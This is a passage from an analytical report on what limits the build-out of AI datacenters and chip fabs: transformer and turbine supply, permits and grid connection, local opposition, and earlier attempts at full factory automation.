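The production cycle accounts for very little of the delivery time. NIAC's *Addressing the Critical Shortage of Power Transformers* (2024), a draft report by a council that advises the American president on infrastructure, put the wait at two to four years, up from months in 2020. One American factory quoted five years. NIAC also cited the consultancy Wood Mackenzie, which found that average lead times had risen from about 50 weeks in 2021 to 120 weeks in 2024, more than ten times the length of even an 80-day production cycle.

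Smaller transformers became scarce as well. The Department of Energy says lead times for distribution transformers, which serve homes and businesses, were three to six months in 2019 and 12 to 30 months in 2023. Prices of distribution and large power transformers rose by about 40% after inflation between 2020 and 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Electricity Distribution Transformers*.

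The accounts of GE Vernova, the American company that took over General Electric's power businesses, allow a rough estimate of the queue in late 2026. Phillips (2026), in *GE Vernova Beats, Raises Guidance and Buys Trench Group*, reported that the division that makes its transformers and switchgear had an equipment backlog of $42.2 billion at the end of September and revenue of $3.9 billion for the quarter. At that rate the backlog would take about 2.7 years to clear. The backlog had grown 60% in a year and revenue 51%, so the same calculation for a year earlier gives about 2.6 years, which means the queue has hardly lengthened. The estimate is crude because the division also sells other equipment and services, and because GE Vernova bought Prolec GE early in the year, which raised both backlog and revenue.

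### Turbine blades

A gas turbine burns fuel in compressed air and sends the hot gas through rows of blades that turn a shaft. In the largest models the gas reaches about 1,600°C, above the melting point of the nickel alloy in the blades. The blades survive because they have cool air flowing through channels inside them and a ceramic coating on the surface.

To cast a blade, a foundry first makes a ceramic core in the shape of the cooling channels and moulds a wax copy of the blade around it. Workers or robots dip the wax in ceramic slurry several times, letting each layer dry, and then melt out the wax and pour in the metal. For the most demanding blades, the furnace lowers the mould slowly into a cooler zone so that the metal solidifies from one end as a single crystal. At 3 millimetres a minute, a 45-centimetre blade takes two and a half hours. Going faster can start stray crystals that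 ruin the blade.

The blade then goes through a long heat treatment, chemical removal of the core, drilling, X-ray inspection and two or more layers of coating. A flaw at any stage can mean scrapping the blade. A foundry can install more furnaces, but each new one needs its own trials before it yields enough good blades, much as a new tool does in a fab. Only a few companies cast the most advanced blades, and aircraft engine makers compete for the same foundries.

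GE Vernova's backlog shows how quickly demand has grown. The figures in the table combine firm orders with reservations for production slots.

| Date | Gas turbine backlog and reservations (GW) |
|---|---|
| June 2025 | 55 |
| September 2025 | 62 |
| December 2025 | 83 |
| March 2026 | 100 |
| June 2026 | 116 |
| December 2026 | at least 130 (forecast) |

The first two figures come from GE Vernova (2025). The next two come from the company's later results, cited as GE Vernova for the end of 2025 and GE Vernova (2026) for March. In April the company expected to reach at least 110 gigawatts by the end of the year, and it passed that level by June. Martucci (2026), in *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*, reported that the company was already taking reservations for 2031. The December forecast comes from ServerNews' *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд* (2026).

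If the 116 gigawatts fill GE Vernova's schedule from July 2026 to the end of 2030, the company plans to deliver an average of about 26 gigawatts a year. It signed agreements for 52 gigawatts in the first three quarters of 2026, a pace of almost 70 a year. At that pace, the queue would keep growing even if output averaged 39 gigawatts a year, 50% more than planned.

### Skill or caution

Skill is not the only limit on output, because manufacturers have a great deal of money left over that they could spend on making more. GE Vernova expects $16 billion to $17 billion of free cash flow in 2026 and has doubled its authorised share buyback to $20 billion, according to Phillips. Its German rival Siemens Energy made €8.8 billion in free cash flow before tax in its latest financial year and announced up to €9 billion in additional buybacks, according to Windkraft-Journal's *Alle Finanzziele erreicht*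 (2026). GE Vernova is also spending about $5.3 billion to buy Prolec GE and a reported $9 billion to buy Trench Group, a maker of high-voltage equipment, but buying existing factories doesn't by itself add output.

Manufacturers have good reasons to be careful. American power companies ordered far too many gas turbines around 2000 and then cancelled many of the orders. General Electric bought the power business of the French company Alstom in 2015, shortly before demand for turbines fell, and wrote off about $22 billion in 2018. Siemens Energy announced 7,800 job cuts in 2021 and made heavy losses a few years ago, mostly on wind turbines. The company has now reported a record profit and is hiring, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *4,1 Milliarden Euro* (2026).

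Suppose a new production line costs $600 million, takes two years to build and earns $200 million a year when running at capacity. It needs three years at capacity to pay for itself, so orders have to stay high for five years after the decision to build. If AI and robots cut the building time to one year, orders would need to stay high for only four. That would lower the risk, but nobody can be sure that datacenters will still be buying turbines in 2031.

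Customers can take on more of the risk by paying deposits, as they can with ASML, and datacenter operators are well placed to do this. Datacenter operators make up about 20% of GE Vernova's roughly 100 gas equipment customers, according to ServerNews. GE Vernova expects its average price per kilowatt to be almost 50% higher in 2026 than in 2025. Higher prices make a new factory more attractive, but they also let a manufacturer earn more without building one, since at 50% higher prices, 20 gigawatts of turbines bring in as much as 30 did before.

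A company can have spare cash and still be unable to find enough winders or castings, so the buybacks don't prove that caution is the only cause. GAO's *Electricity Grid* (2023), a study by the audit office of the US Congress, reported that utilities blamed limited factory capacity and shortages of labour and materials. The Department of Energy also lists trouble recruiting, training and keeping skilled workers, and shortages of copper, aluminium and the special steel for cores. Hiring quickly would leave a factory with a large share of half-trained winders, the same problem that arises with fab technicians and electricians.

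Manufacturers' caution probably explains why the factories were so small when demand took off, and shortages of skilled labour and castings limit how fast they can grow now. AI and robots could help with the shortages. They would do less about the caution, except by making a new factory quicker and cheaper to build.

### What is expanding, and when

Hitachi Energy announced in September 2025 a $457 million factory in Virginia for large transformers, due to open in 2028. Mitsubishi Heavy Industries said in 2025 that it aimed to double its gas turbine output within two years. GE Vernova's chief executive, Scott Strazik, said in September 2026 that the company was accelerating its gas power capacity additions by 50% that year, according to Insider Monkey's *GE Vernova (GEV) Has a $176 Billion Backlog*. It isn't clear whether he meant 50% more output or an expansion 50% larger than planned.

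The incumbents also lose business by expanding slowly. ServerNews reports that South Korea's Doosan Enerbility has overtaken Siemens Energy in the number of gas turbine orders from the United States.

An analyst in Industrial News' *Can the US catch up to transformer demand?* expected supply constraints on transformers to last "well into the 2030s". The analyst also urged utilities to standardise their designs. Winders get faster when they make the same coil repeatedly, and a robot is much easier to program for one coil than for 50 different ones.

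### Automation in the factories

Virginia Transformer has a machine that cuts the core steel and stacks each sheet in its final position. The company says this practically eliminates human error and reduces energy losses, but gives no figure for output. GE Vernova is investing in AI to automate its business processes and expects this to improve its profit margins, which is different from making more turbines.

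If a factory has room for 12 transformers at once and each takes 60 days to build, it makes 73 a year. If automation cut that to 50 days, the factory would make almost 88 a year in the same space, and a three-year queue would shrink to two and a half years.

A faster stacking machine would not speed up transformer production if the coils, which factories make at the same time as the core, took longer. It would free some workers for other jobs, but they might not know how to wind coils. Automating winding would probably help more, but it is harder because the designs are custom.

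### Other ways to get power

Delay is costly enough to make expensive substitutes worth buying. An idle one-gigawatt site loses about $600 million a month, so its owner could pay $1 billion extra to get power two months sooner and still come out ahead.

The costs and waits below are approximate figures for equipment bought in 2025, except for the solar example. Demand has probably pushed most of them up since.

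| Source | Cost per kilowatt | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Gas engines | $1,500–2,000 | 1–2 years |
| Aircraft-derived turbines | $1,500–2,000 | 1.5–3 years; less if rented |
| Fuel cells | $3,000–4,000 | Months |
| Solar with batteries | About $6,400 | 1–2 years |
| Cutting load at peak times | Very little | Depends on the grid operator |

Gas engines work like very large car engines and produce up to about 20 megawatts each, so a one-gigawatt site needs at least 50, plus spares. Many more factories can make them than can make large turbines. Aircraft-derived turbines are jet engines that drive a generator. They start quickly and are small enough to move by truck, but their blades come from the same foundries as aircraft parts, so the casting shortage affects them too.

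Fuel cells make electricity from gas without burning it. They have no turbine blades, and manufacturers can build them as identical modules and install them quickly. They cost about twice as much as engines. For a one-gigawatt site, the difference might be $1.5 billion to $2 billion, but avoiding about three months of delay would make up for it.

The solar figure assumes a site that draws one gigawatt around the clock. If panels produce on average a quarter of their peak output, the site needs four gigawatts of them, plus 16 gigawatt-hours of batteries to carry it through 16 hours without sun. At $1 a watt for panels and $150 a kilowatt-hour for batteries, that comes to $6.4 billion, before any allowance for cloudy weeks. Solar needs no fuel, but the panels take up a lot of land. Using fewer panels and burning some gas would cut the cost considerably.

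Solid-state transformers use electronic switches that allow a much smaller core, so they need less copper and steel. One large cloud company has ordered a 6-megawatt outdoor unit from GE Vernova, according to ServerNews. The price isn't public. A one-gigawatt site would need about 167 units of that size. Solid-state transformers would mainly replace the smaller transformers near the server halls, not the large one at the substation, and their electronics come from chip factories. The technology is only now getting its first orders, so it is unlikely to relieve the shortage for several years.

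The cheapest option may be for a datacenter to use less power when the grid is busiest, so that existing grid equipment can serve one more customer. Halving the computing at a one-gigawatt site for 50 hours a year would waste about $24 million of equipment time, based on Epoch AI's estimate that such a site costs $8.5 billion a year. The site would lose about as much by waiting a day for power. It could avoid that loss by running on batteries or backup generators during those 50 hours, if its permits allowed.

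## Permits, grid connection and local consent

A developer who has turbines, transformers and crews still needs permission to build a datacenter and to draw power from the grid. People often use "permitting" to mean three sources of delay that AI affects differently. Paperwork, such as studies, drawings and forms, takes less time when software does part of it. AI doesn't shorten a waiting period fixed by law, such as 30 days for public comments. A council, a regulator or the voters may also be entitled to reject the project, however good the application is.

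### What a developer has to ask for

Suppose a developer wants to build a one-gigawatt campus on American farmland, with gas turbines on site. The developer needs the county to rezone the land for industrial use. County planners review the application, the county advertises a public hearing, and elected officials vote. If they approve the rezoning, neighbours can still sue.

The turbines need an air permit, usually from the state's environmental agency, which applies the federal Clean Air Act. The developer models how the exhaust will spread and proposes pollution controls. The agency's engineers check the work and publish a draft permit for public comment. If the builders have to fill in wetlands, they also need a permit from the Army Corps of Engineers.

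The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires a federal review only if a federal agency has to act, for example by funding the project, leasing it land or issuing certain permits, so many private datacenters never need one. For projects with large effects, the agency writes an environmental impact statement. These statements make up roughly 1% of federal reviews, according to the White House (2025). The Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025) reports that the median statement finished in 2024 took 2.2 years from the first public notice, 28% less than in 2020.

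| Approval | Who decides | Time | Can they refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoning | County or city officials | 3–12 months | Yes, with wide discretion |
| Air permit | State agency | A few months; up to a year for a large source | Mainly if the project would break air-quality rules |
| Wetlands permit | Army Corps of Engineers | About 45 days for small areas; a year or more for large ones | Yes, if the damage is avoidable |
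| Impact statement | Federal agency | 2.2 years (median) | The agency can withhold its money, land or permit |
| Grid connection | Utility and grid operator | One to several years, with construction | Rarely, but they can make the developer wait |

Only the figure for impact statements is an official median. The others are typical ranges or legal limits. A developer can pursue most of these approvals at the same time, so the slowest one, often the grid connection, determines the date.

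### Joining the grid

Before a large customer connects, engineers simulate the network on its busiest days, with a major line or power plant out of service. If the new load would overload any equipment, the utility has to upgrade it first. Each project changes the results for those behind it in the queue, so when one drops out, the engineers may have to rerun the simulation. Developers make this worse by asking several utilities to serve the same planned datacenter.

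There is no official national median for how long datacenters wait to connect to the grid. Power plants, which go through a similar study, have recently taken more than four years from application to operation, up from less than two in the early 2000s. In New York, datacenter developers had requested nearly 12 gigawatts by May 2026, more than 8 of them in 2025, according to the law firm Linklaters.

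Software can already do grid connection studies quickly. MISO, the grid operator for much of the Midwest, spent two years manually studying a large group of projects. A program from the company Pearl Street reproduced the study in 10 days with largely similar results, according to Utility Dive. The comparison probably overstates the time saved, because the original team also had to chase missing data and deal with projects that changed or withdrew.

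PJM, the largest American grid operator, uses HyperQ, an AI tool from Google's Tapestry project, to review power plants' applications to connect to the grid. More than 800 projects applied in the first cycle of its reformed process (PJM, 2026), and PJM accepted over 700. PJM said in August that it would evaluate the tool's effect during that cycle (PJM, 2026), so it had no measured time saving to report.

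Faster grid-connection studies would help less if projects stalled afterwards. In 2025, PJM said that about 54 gigawatts of generation had finished its studies and had signed or been offered connection agreements. Building those plants then depended on permits, supply chains and financing. Latitude Media reports that getting power to a large datacenter site typically takes more than a year after the permits are in place.

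The rules for connecting datacenters to the grid are in dispute. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees the interstate grid, while states regulate sales to customers, and a large datacenter involves both. In June 2026 FERC told regional grid operators to fix their rules but stopped short of what the Trump administration wanted (Sorg and Paullin 2026, *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules*). In October it rejected most of a plan by the grid operator PJM to cut power at peak times to large customers that had not brought matching new generation. FERC's objections were legal rather than technical. It said that the plan intruded on state powers and appeared discriminatory (Howland 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*).

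Five grid operators filed new plans in November (Patel, 2026, *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration*). PJM now proposes to study large customers and power plants together in a one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*).

### Why faster drafting may not bring a faster decision

The best-measured AI tool for environmental review is PermitAI, which the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory is developing for the Department of Energy. The laboratory and OpenAI built a test called DraftNEPABench (PNNL, 2026). Its 102 cases come from published impact statements by 19 federal agencies, according to ExecutiveGov. Nineteen specialists concluded that AI agents could save one to five hours per subsection, or up to roughly 15% of the time spent drafting sections (Department of Energy).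 This estimate is based on test tasks and doesn't show whether agencies have finished statements sooner.

If drafting takes up half of the median 2.2-year review, cutting drafting time by 15% would shorten the review by two months, and even instant drafting would leave 13 months. Much of the rest is consultation. For example, if a project may harm an endangered species, the law allows wildlife officials 135 days for a formal consultation and written opinion. Officials could finish early, but field surveys may have to wait for the season when the animals are present.

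Faster drafting also invites more applications. In a simple model of an office that handles cases one at a time, with irregular arrivals,

average time per case = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

If the office can handle 100 cases a year and receives 90, the average case takes about five weeks. If AI raises capacity to 115 but cheaper applications raise the number received to 112, the average case takes four months, about three times as long, even though the office handles more cases.

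Opponents can use the same tools to write more objections. Agencies have to answer the significant ones, and reviewing 10,000 comments at 20 minutes each would take about 3,300 hours, or well over a year of one person's time. AI can sort the comments and group duplicates, but an official still has to decide which points have merit. Experienced officials are also getting scarcer. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) said in July 2025 that it was cutting its staff by about 23%.

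Finally, opponents can sue, and an error in an AI-written draft would give them grounds. The R Street Institute (2021), a free-market think tank, found that agencies that spent longer preparing their reviews tended to win more often in court. The Forest Service, which works quickly, was 1.4 times as likely to face a lawsuit as other agencies. These are only correlations, and the Forest Service also approves logging, which attracts lawsuits anyway. But if faster reviews do lead to more lawsuits or losses in court, litigation would use up some of the time saved in drafting.

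Cities also use software to check building plans against the code. Los Angeles introduced such a tool in 2025 for people rebuilding after that year's fires. It suits houses because the same code questions come up repeatedly. The city doesn't seem to have published how many violations the tool misses. Building permits rarely hold up large datacenters.

### New rules in Washington

The federal government has been trying to shorten its environmental reviews. A 2023 law set a two-year deadline for impact statements, but agencies met it for only 39% of the statements they completed afterwards, up from 29% before, according to C3 News Magazine. In 2025 the Supreme Court told judges to defer more to agencies about what a review must cover, and Congress let developers pay extra for a one-year review. In February 2025 the Council on Environmental Quality withdrew the national rules for carrying out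 the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) and told agencies to write or revise their own procedures. It made the withdrawal final in January 2026 (National Law Review).

A July 2025 executive order directed agencies to speed up permits for datacenters that add more than 100 megawatts of demand, partly by using exemptions from review and opening federal land. A 2024 law had already exempted some subsidised fabs from NEPA, including those where construction began before the end of 2024.

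These changes matter most for projects that depend on federal money or land. They don't bind a county council voting on a rezoning.

### Micron's fab in New York

In 2022, the memory maker Micron announced a $100 billion complex of up to four fabs in Clay, New York. The project needed state and county approval, and because Micron sought federal chipmaking subsidies under the CHIPS Act, it also needed a federal environmental impact statement.

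The county's development agency accepted the final impact statement for Micron's project on 7 November 2025. In December the state issued nine permits, with conditions that include protecting wetlands (*DEC clears path for Micron project in Central New York*, 2025). On 16 December the Commerce Department approved the subsidy, according to NIST's *The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) and the CHIPS Act*. Micron broke ground on 16 January 2026, a little over three years after the announcement.

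After its 16 January groundbreaking in New York, Micron had ten and a half weeks to clear hundreds of acres of trees. Rules protecting endangered bats forbid cutting there from 1 April to 31 October, according to Particle.news' *Micron Sets Jan. 16 Groundbreaking for New York Megafab*. If the permits had come 11 weeks later, Micron would have had to wait until November, a delay of more than nine months. Finishing the paperwork a few weeks sooner could therefore save most of a year if it allowed cutting before 1 April, or no time if the permits still arrived during the ban.

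Two groups sued to void the county's approval. They argued that the county paid too little attention to toxic PFAS chemicals, greenhouse gases and the loss of about 200 acres of wetlands, and that the approval lacked enforceable promises to hire locally (Particle.news' *Micron Breaks Ground on $100 Billion NY Chip Campus*). The lawsuit did not stop Micron from breaking ground.

Permits explain only part of the delay to Micron's New York project. According to the Central New York Business Journal, the first fab was due to be built between the fourth quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2028. The final impact statement moved the start to the second quarter of 2026 and the end to the third quarter of 2030. The start slipped six months and the finish 27, so 21 months of the delay came from a longer construction period. Micron said it had updated its dates to match how long new American fabs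 actually take to build (WRVO, 2025). It may also have had commercial reasons, because it was speeding up its second fab in Idaho and reallocating its subsidies at the time (Tom's Hardware, 2025).

Micron poured the first concrete for its New York chip fab in July 2026, more than three months ahead of schedule (Obando, 2026, *Micron pours first concrete at $100B New York chip fab*). Reports differ on when production will begin. *4년 기다린 마이크론 뉴욕 메가팹…2029년부터 D램 생산* (박, 2026) gives 2029, but *Albany just ran its first wafers on a new chipmaking tool* (2026) puts the first wafers in 2030.

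### xAI's turbines

xAI got its power in Memphis quickly by running gas turbines before it had permits for them. At its first site, the county approved 15 turbines in July 2025, about a year after the first ones arrived. For Colossus 2, xAI put 27 turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. State officials told the company that it needed no air permit because the units were "temporary" and "mobile", according to Rozier, in *NAACP sues xAI over data center turbines in Southaven*. The EPA later ruled that such turbines need permits before they run, says Earthjustice, which represents the civil rights group NAACP in a lawsuit against xAI.

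Mississippi held a public hearing in February 2026 after only a few days' notice, and approved 41 turbines on 10 March, three weeks after the hearing. *Inside Memphis' fight against xAI*, a timeline by SELC, which also represents the NAACP, calls that "absurdly short". The NAACP's lawyers appealed against the permit in April and sued xAI five days later. They had announced the lawsuit in February because the Clean Air Act requires citizens to give 60 days' notice before suing.

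The Justice Department, Mississippi's governor and a Defense Department official all sided with xAI in the NAACP's lawsuit over its turbines in Southaven, according to Mississippi Today's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk's xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026). On 19 October, Judge Debra Brown rejected the Justice Department's attempt to end the case (Jones, 2026, *xAI Citizen Suit Tests Clean Air Act Claims*), and on 30 October she rejected xAI's. She held that the turbines are not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's air rules, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026). She has not yet decided whether xAI broke the law.

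The plaintiffs want penalties of up to $124,400 per day of violation, according to Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Launches Clean Air Lawsuit Over xAI 'Colossus' Data Center*. They say the violations began on 1 August 2025, 221 days before the permit of 10 March 2026, so the penalty could reach about $27 million. An idle one-gigawatt site loses about $20 million a day, so a company that expected only the fine would do better to start before it had a permit and pay the fine. The penalty would be much larger if the court counted each turbine separately, and an order to switch the turbines off would cost the company more than either penalty.

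Earthjustice says the plant could emit more than 1,700 tonnes of smog-forming nitrogen oxides a year (The Law Reporters' *NAACP Sues Musk's xAI, Alleging Illegal Operation of Gas Turbines in Mississippi*), while Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* reports an alleged 5,000 tons. The two figures may cover different sets of turbines. Both are far above the 250 tons at which federal law usually requires its strictest review of a new plant.

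### Towns that say no

American communities passed more than 300 bans or moratoriums on datacenters between 2023 and the end of June 2026, most of them in 2026 (Chang, 2026, *Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans*). By October the count was nearly 500 (ABC 10 News San Diego, 2026, *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers*). In Monterey Park, California, 88% of voters approved a permanent ban (McGuireWoods, *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry*).

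States have been more hesitant. Maine's governor vetoed a datacenter moratorium in April because it had no exemption for a project already under way at a former mill (Rockefeller Institute). In July, New York became the first state to impose one, with a one-year halt on environmental permits for new datacenters that can use 50 megawatts or more.

It is less clear how much the opposition has slowed construction. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) counted at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition had blocked or delayed in three months. The number of opposition groups grew from 396 to 833 over the same period (Fortune, 2026). But the engineering consultancy Exponent (2025) found that some projects listed as blocked in an earlier Data Center Watch report had faced no local opposition, and that in some cases the developer had withdrawn a plan and proposed a similar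 one nearby.

SemiAnalysis checked the moratoriums project by project. Of about 21 gigawatts planned in the affected areas, it expected delays to three projects totaling 2.3 gigawatts, about 6% of the 38 gigawatts it forecast for 2027. Most moratoriums did not apply to the project's site, permit or timing, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. The two counts can both be right, because opponents can also stop a project with a zoning vote or a lawsuit.

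SemiAnalysis left out a pause by the Texas environmental regulator, which could matter more than any single town's ban. An audit of existing plans also can't count projects that developers never propose. *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026) notes that governments increasingly restrict datacenters before anyone applies to build one. If so, the effect of these restrictions would show up mostly after 2027.

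### How China differs

In China the government that grants permission usually owns the land and wants the investment. A city can lease out a plot it has already zoned and levelled, often in an industrial park. Officials have often already assessed the environmental effects of the park as a whole. By law, regulators have 60 days to decide on a full environmental report after receiving it. State companies run nearly all of the grid and build ahead of demand. China added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, about eight times as much as the United States, though much of it was solar. Residents can complain, but they can't vote a project down and seldom stop one in court.

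China also refuses projects, but the refusals come from government planners, who have steered datacenters away from the crowded eastern cities and towards the west, where power is cheaper. Although Chinese fabs get approved quickly, between 1990 and 2020 they took on average only about five weeks less to build than American ones.

### The case for review

People who live next to a gas plant or a filled-in wetland suffer harms that the developer doesn't, and a hearing may be their only chance to object before the damage is done. The Center for Progressive Reform, which supports stronger regulation, argues that environmental reviews are rarely the main cause of delay and points out that up to 98% of federal decisions avoid a full impact statement. Most of the delay in Micron's schedule came from construction, which fits that argument.

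Delay also costs much less before construction than after the servers are installed. A developer waiting for a rezoning has mostly paid for land, lawyers and engineers. Lost sales can still be large, and a rival with a permit may take the customers.

Turner Lee and West, in *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight*, argue for holding companies accountable instead of simply pausing construction. New York is trying to do something similar during its pause. State agencies are preparing a single impact statement on the effects of datacenters in general, such as energy and water use, air quality and noise (ECOS). Later applicants could rely on it for the questions that every site raises and study only what is particular to their own, much as developers in a Chinese industrial park do. Towns would keep the right to refuse.

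## What earlier attempts at full automation achieved

Hardly anyone carries wafers in a modern fab, but chipmakers took about thirty years to get there from the first automated line. Over roughly the same period, attempts to automate car plants and building sites mostly fell short of their aims.

### Carrying wafers

Through the 1980s and much of the 1990s, operators carried boxes of wafers from tool to tool and loaded them by hand. Some fabs installed machines that moved boxes between bays, the aisles where the tools stand. People still loaded the tools inside each bay, according to Semiconductor Digest's *Material handling trends in semiconductor cleanrooms*.

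The change came with 300-millimetre wafers. These have about 2.25 times the area of the older 200-millimetre wafers, so a fab gets more chips from each pass through its tools (Manufacturing Tomorrow). They are also heavier. Kurosaki, Nagao and colleagues (1997), at Fujitsu, expected people to find the loads difficult to carry. A full carrier weighs around eight kilograms, and an operator would have had to lift one many times a shift.

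The machines of the time could not adjust to a shelf a few centimetres too high, as people easily can. The industry had to standardise loading heights and the zones where a carrier could sit, among other things, according to Semiconductor Digest's *New tools and fabs demand 300mm automation optimization*. The sealed carriers grew out of work that Mihir Parikh, a veteran of an automated line at IBM, did with a team at Hewlett-Packard. The idea took 20 years to become standard, according to Chip History's *Mihir on the History of Automation in the Semiconductor Industry*.

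The first 300-millimetre fabs automated transport only between bays, and staff pushed carts within each bay. This left them about as productive as older fabs. Later fabs added vehicles that run on ceiling tracks and lower wafer carriers straight onto tools, so staff no longer had to collect wafers at the end of each bay.

Software took over the decisions that operators made when they carried lots between tools. It stores the steps each lot needs, finds a free tool, checks the tool's settings and latest test results, and selects the recipe. This prevents mistakes such as an operator confusing two long recipe names that differ only in a "1" and an "I". The software can also lengthen or shorten a step to suit what the previous one left on the wafer. If a measurement looks wrong, a well-automated fab measures the lot again without a person's help, which might delay the lot by two hours instead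 of four.

While the new 300mm fabs were being built, Semiconductor Digest's *300mm is reshaping the factory automation market* forecast that they would need 50% fewer operators, but it expected better use of the tools to be the biggest benefit. At IBM's automated plant, people touched wafers only when loading them into a carrier at the start or when a tool failed, according to eWeek's *IBMs Chip Plant Elevates Automation*. The article puts the cost of fully automating a plant at $100 million or more. That was easy to justify when one carrier could hold up to $2 million worth of chips, a figure from Automation World's *Making Every Chip Count*.

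Fabs still employ a lot of people. TSMC plans to have around 2,000 at each of its Arizona fabs. Engineers design experiments and decide what to do with lots that the software has put on hold. Technicians maintain and repair the tools. If a wafer shatters inside a tool, software can send the wafers next to it for inspection, but a person still has to clean up the pieces. Automation mostly eliminated carrying, loading, typing and looking things up.

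Wafers are unusually easy for machines to handle because they are all flat discs of the same size, carried in sealed boxes of the same shape through clean rooms kept at a constant temperature. The differences between wafers that matter to engineers are nanometres deep, so they don't affect the vehicles that carry the boxes. Stiff datacenter cables are harder for machines to handle because they bend differently each time someone pulls them.

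### Project SWIFT

By the mid-1970s, IBM had automated nearly all of chip fabrication, not just moving wafers. In 1970 William Harding took over a manufacturing research group at East Fishkill, New York, and told it to build a line that could turn a bare wafer into finished circuits in a day instead of the usual month or more. He wanted designers to be able to test a circuit the day after they submitted it.

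The group picked a memory chip that IBM already made at the same site, so it could compare results. On the ordinary line, a wafer spent less than 48 hours in processing and many weeks waiting. The engineers found that they could shorten some steps and, if wafers moved on quickly, drop others, especially chemical cleaning. These changes cut processing to less than 15 hours. Before building anything, they rushed small wafers through a laboratory by hand and got working circuits in about 15 hours.

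They then divided the process into five sealed enclosures, each holding all the equipment needed between one pattern exposure and the next. A monorail carried wafers one at a time between the enclosures and the lithography machines. Storage points along the way held wafers when something broke down.

Equipment reliability was the main weakness, so the engineers preferred simple mechanisms. For example, the machines that spin wafers to spread the light-sensitive coating usually needed speed controllers, which often failed. The engineers avoided them by locking the motors to the frequency of the mains supply. The only operation that still needed a person was aligning the wafer before each exposure.

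Project SWIFT made five continuous runs between mid-1974 and early 1975, the longest lasting 12 days. It averaged 58 wafers a day. A wafer took about 20 hours, including 14 hours of processing. The project's yield eventually matched the best that the conventional line had achieved.

Suppose the ordinary line took 30 days, or 720 hours. SWIFT then saved 700 hours, and faster processing accounts for only about 34 of them. The rest was waiting. Some waiting comes from carrying wafers in lots, since a tool that treats one wafer at a time leaves the other 24 idle. Much of it comes from keeping tools busy. In the simple queuing model that applies to a permit office,

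average time at a tool = processing time / (1 − u)

where u is the share of the time the tool is busy. At 70% a wafer spends 3.3 times its processing time at the tool, and at 90% it spends ten times. Real fabs do better than this, because several copies of a tool can share one queue, but the pattern is the same. Cutting u from 90% to 70% would shorten the wait dramatically, and the fab would need 29% more tools to make as many wafers. If its tools cost $15 billion, that is another $4.3 billion.

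This is probably the main reason why fabs do not run like SWIFT. A chipmaker with very expensive tools usually earns more by producing more wafers than by finishing each one sooner. SWIFT also made a single product with only four patterns, on equipment that IBM had designed specially, whereas a commercial fab may run many products through the same tools. Another reason was internal to IBM, which meant the project to lead to a factory for its next generation of computers but cancelled those computers in 1975. Outsiders had little information about the project for years. IBM's account of running the line, *The first automated semiconductor manufacturing system in the industry* (Wu, 1988), was an internal report that the company later made public.

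SWIFT took about five hours for each patterned layer. The fastest modern fabs take 19 hours, and the industry average is 36. At 19 hours per layer, a chip with 80 layers would take 63 days. At five hours, it would take 17. Modern layers involve more processing, so 17 days isn't realistic, but a good part of the difference comes from how heavily fabs choose to use their tools. During a ramp, when engineers have to wait for wafers before they can learn from each change, a fab might benefit from buying more spare tool capacity.

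### General Motors

General Motors tried to solve a cost problem with automation in the 1980s. After visiting a Toyota factory, chief executive Roger Smith decided that robots were the answer to Japanese competition. One early project, in Saginaw, Michigan, was supposed to have 4,000 robots and cut up to two years from the company's five-year production cycle, according to Armstrong and Shah's *A Smarter Strategy for Using Robots*. The Tuck School of Business's *GM and the Great Automation Solution* puts the cost of the whole programme at $40 billion to $45 billion.

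The Hamtramck plant in Detroit opened in 1985 with 260 robots and 50 automated vehicles, at a cost of $500 million, according to the University of Texas' *GM's Plants*. The robots damaged one another, smashed cars, fitted the wrong equipment and sprayed paint in the wrong places. Nobody corrected them in time because the monitoring computers produced more data than workers had time to read, according to the same source.

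In November 1986, The Christian Science Monitor's *GM's downshifts big plans for high-tech wonders in its plants* reported that two of General Motors' newest plants employed more people and were less productive than many of its rivals' older ones. GM also dropped a plan to build a new family of cars on individual robot carriers instead of a moving line, because engineers could not get the computers and carriers working in time. Its best American plant was NUMMI, a joint venture with Toyota in Fremont, California, which used relatively little automation.

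By 1986 General Motors was making 11.7 cars per employee, compared with 16.1 at Ford and 57.7 at Toyota. This overstates the gap with Toyota, which bought many more of its parts from suppliers, while General Motors made most of its own. A better measure is the change over time, and an internal study in 1985 found that the Japanese cost advantage was the same after four years of heavy spending. Some plants ran at half capacity because of faults in the computer systems, and the technicians who looked after the robots cost more than the line workers they replaced.

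NUMMI suggests that General Motors automated too early. Toyota first made each step consistent, with trained workers who noticed and fixed problems. A robot added to a step that varies will repeat the faults. General Motors also had troubles unrelated to robots, such as strikes and a weak range of small cars, so its falling market share is weaker evidence about automation than the state of its plants.

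### Tesla's Model 3

NUMMI closed in 2010 and Tesla took over its building, where it tried to automate more than General Motors had. Tesla first simplified the design of the Model 3. The car's general assembly line, where workers and machines fit parts to the painted body, had fewer than 50 steps, about 70% fewer than a conventional line. Every Model 3 shared one body frame, while the Model S had more than 80.

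Tesla's output was still far below plan in early 2018. In its letter to shareholders that spring, Tesla (2018) admitted to "adding too much automation too quickly". It returned parts of the battery module line, some of the material transport and two assembly steps to partly or fully manual work. Musk called the excessive automation his own mistake (Korosec, *Tesla CEO Elon Musk Admits ‘Humans Are Underrated’*, 2018). Tesla also removed a complicated network of conveyor belts (BloombergQuint, *Musk Tips Tesla Cap to Humans After Robots Undercut Model 3*).

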